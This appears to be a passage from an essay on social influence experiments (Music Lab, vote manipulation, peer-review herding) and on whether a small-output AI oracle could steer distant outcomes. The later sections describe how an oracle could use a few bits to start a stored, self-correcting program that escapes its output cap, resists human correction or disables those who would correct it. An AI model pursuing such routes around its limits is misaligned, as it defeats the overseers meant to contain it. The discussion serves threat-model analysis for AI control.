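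Different songs succeeded in different worlds, and the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than among visitors who couldn't see the counts. In a second version of the experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. The songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

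Salganik and colleagues call this unpredictability inherent because knowing more about the songs or the participants wouldn't remove it. That is true of the knowledge a record company could have, but an AI system that also knew who would visit, in what order, and how each would choose could in principle predict the winner. For anyone without that knowledge, the market acted as a mixing amplifier within limits set by the quality of the songs.

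*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) manipulated the early counts that the previous experiment had left to chance. In a similar market with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity of the songs, so that visitors saw the least popular song as the most popular. The false ranking partly came true for most songs, as those with inflated counts gained real popularity and those with deflated counts lost it. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

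A large deliberate change therefore had mostly predictable effects in the same market where small accidental differences had unpredictable ones. The manipulation changed the whole ranking, but describing it takes very little output. If the website's owner carried out the instruction, an AI system would need less than six bits to name one of 48 songs to promote, and only one bit to switch an inversion of the ranking on or off.

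Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the original Music Lab data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A false count can therefore bring a bad song more listeners without making them like it. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another way for a better option to recover. If enough people choose it despite its low ranking, their choices give others a reason to do the same, until it takes the lead.

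### A single vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested a much smaller push on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, MIT News reported. They started some comments with one artificial positive vote and others with one negative vote, and compared both groups with an untouched control group.

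The positive vote made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that early ratings affect later ones. The effect varied with the topic of the comment and with whether a friend or an enemy wrote it.

The negative vote also attracted more negative votes, but it attracted a larger number of positive ones. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains, the net effect was slightly positive but not statistically different from zero. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for voting up, combined with the extra votes that manipulated comments of either kind attracted. An AI system that expected a negative vote to hurt a comment as much as a positive vote helped would have been wrong. To predict the effect,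 it would have needed to know how this community behaved, which it could have learned from a past experiment.

Some institutions may not amplify an early push. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes such a case at ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The trial's organisers tried to have discussions opened by a reviewer who viewed the paper favourably in one group of papers, and by one who viewed it unfavourably in the other. The openers' opinions did differ between the groups, but acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

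| Experiment | Input | Result | Foreseeable direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | Accidental early downloads | Different winners in different worlds | Only for the best and worst songs |
| Salganik and Watts | Inverted popularity ranking | Partly came true, but the best songs recovered | For most songs |
| Muchnik and colleagues | One positive vote | Final ratings 25% higher | Yes, on average |
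| Muchnik and colleagues | One negative vote | Other users cancelled it | No |
| ICML 2020 trial | Opinion of the first reviewer to speak | No significant change | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 1,900 words of argument | Attitudes moved by about 14 points | Yes, on average |

### Chains of different links

Each of these experiments manipulated a quantity and then measured the same quantity, or a closely related one, among people who had seen the manipulation. Even in Music Lab, where effects passed through thousands of visitors, every visitor faced the same kind of choice. None of the experiments followed an effect from an opinion to an election, then to a law and then to a factory, as a plan for a distant catastrophe might require. Their results therefore don't guarantee that the direction of an effect can be foreseen over several different steps.

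A message's effect can disappear quickly along a chain of events. Suppose that each step happens 65 per cent of the time if the previous step happened, and 35 per cent of the time if it didn't. A message that completely determines the first step changes the probability of the second by 30 percentage points, the third by nine points and the sixth by only about a quarter of a point. If the figures for each step are 98 and 2 per cent instead, the message still changes the probability of the sixth by about 82 points.

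The reliability of the links therefore matters more than their number. Organisations and engineers put much of their effort into making links reliable. A payroll department pays the amount on the form, and a computer runs the instruction it receives. A short answer that enters such a chain can have a distant effect that its sender chose, though a change in tone of voice could not.

This is one reason critics don't consider chaos much of an obstacle for a superintelligence. A planner can choose a route that avoids chaotic systems, or alter a system to make it predictable. For example, rapidly vibrating the pivot of a double pendulum can hold it upright. Critics also object that if unpredictable systems made ambitious plans impossible, humans couldn't carry them out either. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than humans, one would have to show that people have already found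 nearly all the regularities that are useful for planning.

AI Impacts discusses a similar claim by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that high intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude from this that humans assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson think this is unlikely. In their view, chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence without removing it, and humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

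Avoiding chaos doesn't guarantee success, because other people can also see a reliable chain and cancel a small push. The opponent in the doubling map does this by flipping the altered digit back, and the users who voted up unfairly rated comments cancelled a push without coordinating. An office manager who notices an odd payment can stop it with one telephone call, even if an AI system spent a year planning it, and the system can't respond if it has used up its output allowance.

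A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* mentioned two exceptions. The push might disable the people who would have corrected it, or it might create something that repairs itself and keeps working towards the original goal, so the sender no longer needs to intervene.

### A few lines of code

A program can carry the effect of a small output. In the discussion of Wentworth's theorem on optimization, one participant imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where the code starts a superintelligence that reshapes every aspect of the world. By Wentworth's measure, sending the code takes little optimization, because the chance of producing such a short program at random isn't extremely small. The participant was puzzled that so little optimization could have such an enormous result.

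The reply was that the sender still couldn't pick a specific goal for the superintelligence without sending more bits. Suppose it could have any of about a billion equally likely goals, so specifying one takes 30 bits. Starting the program gives the sender as much influence as possible, but a sender with ten bits to spare after that can choose among only 1,024 of the goals, about one in every million. A sender with no bits to spare gets whatever goal the program happens to produce.

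That is less reassuring if most of the billion goals would be disastrous for people, because a hostile sender would then not need to choose between them to cause a catastrophe.

The sender can also use information that is already in the world. A short program can make a computer carry out the plan stored in a certain file, which may contain millions of bits that someone else wrote. The 2^n bound still holds, because a random message of the same length would have some chance of naming the same file. But the bound depends on the number of possible messages, and the resulting plan can contain far more than n bits of detail.

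Once the oracle has started the program, the program has its own sensors and outputs, and the cap on the oracle doesn't apply to it. It can correct its course as often as necessary, so the minimum rate for keeping a chaotic process on a chosen path no longer restricts it. It can also respond when people try to cancel its effects. Ten bits are too few to contain such a program, but they are enough to identify one already stored on the computer that receives the answer.
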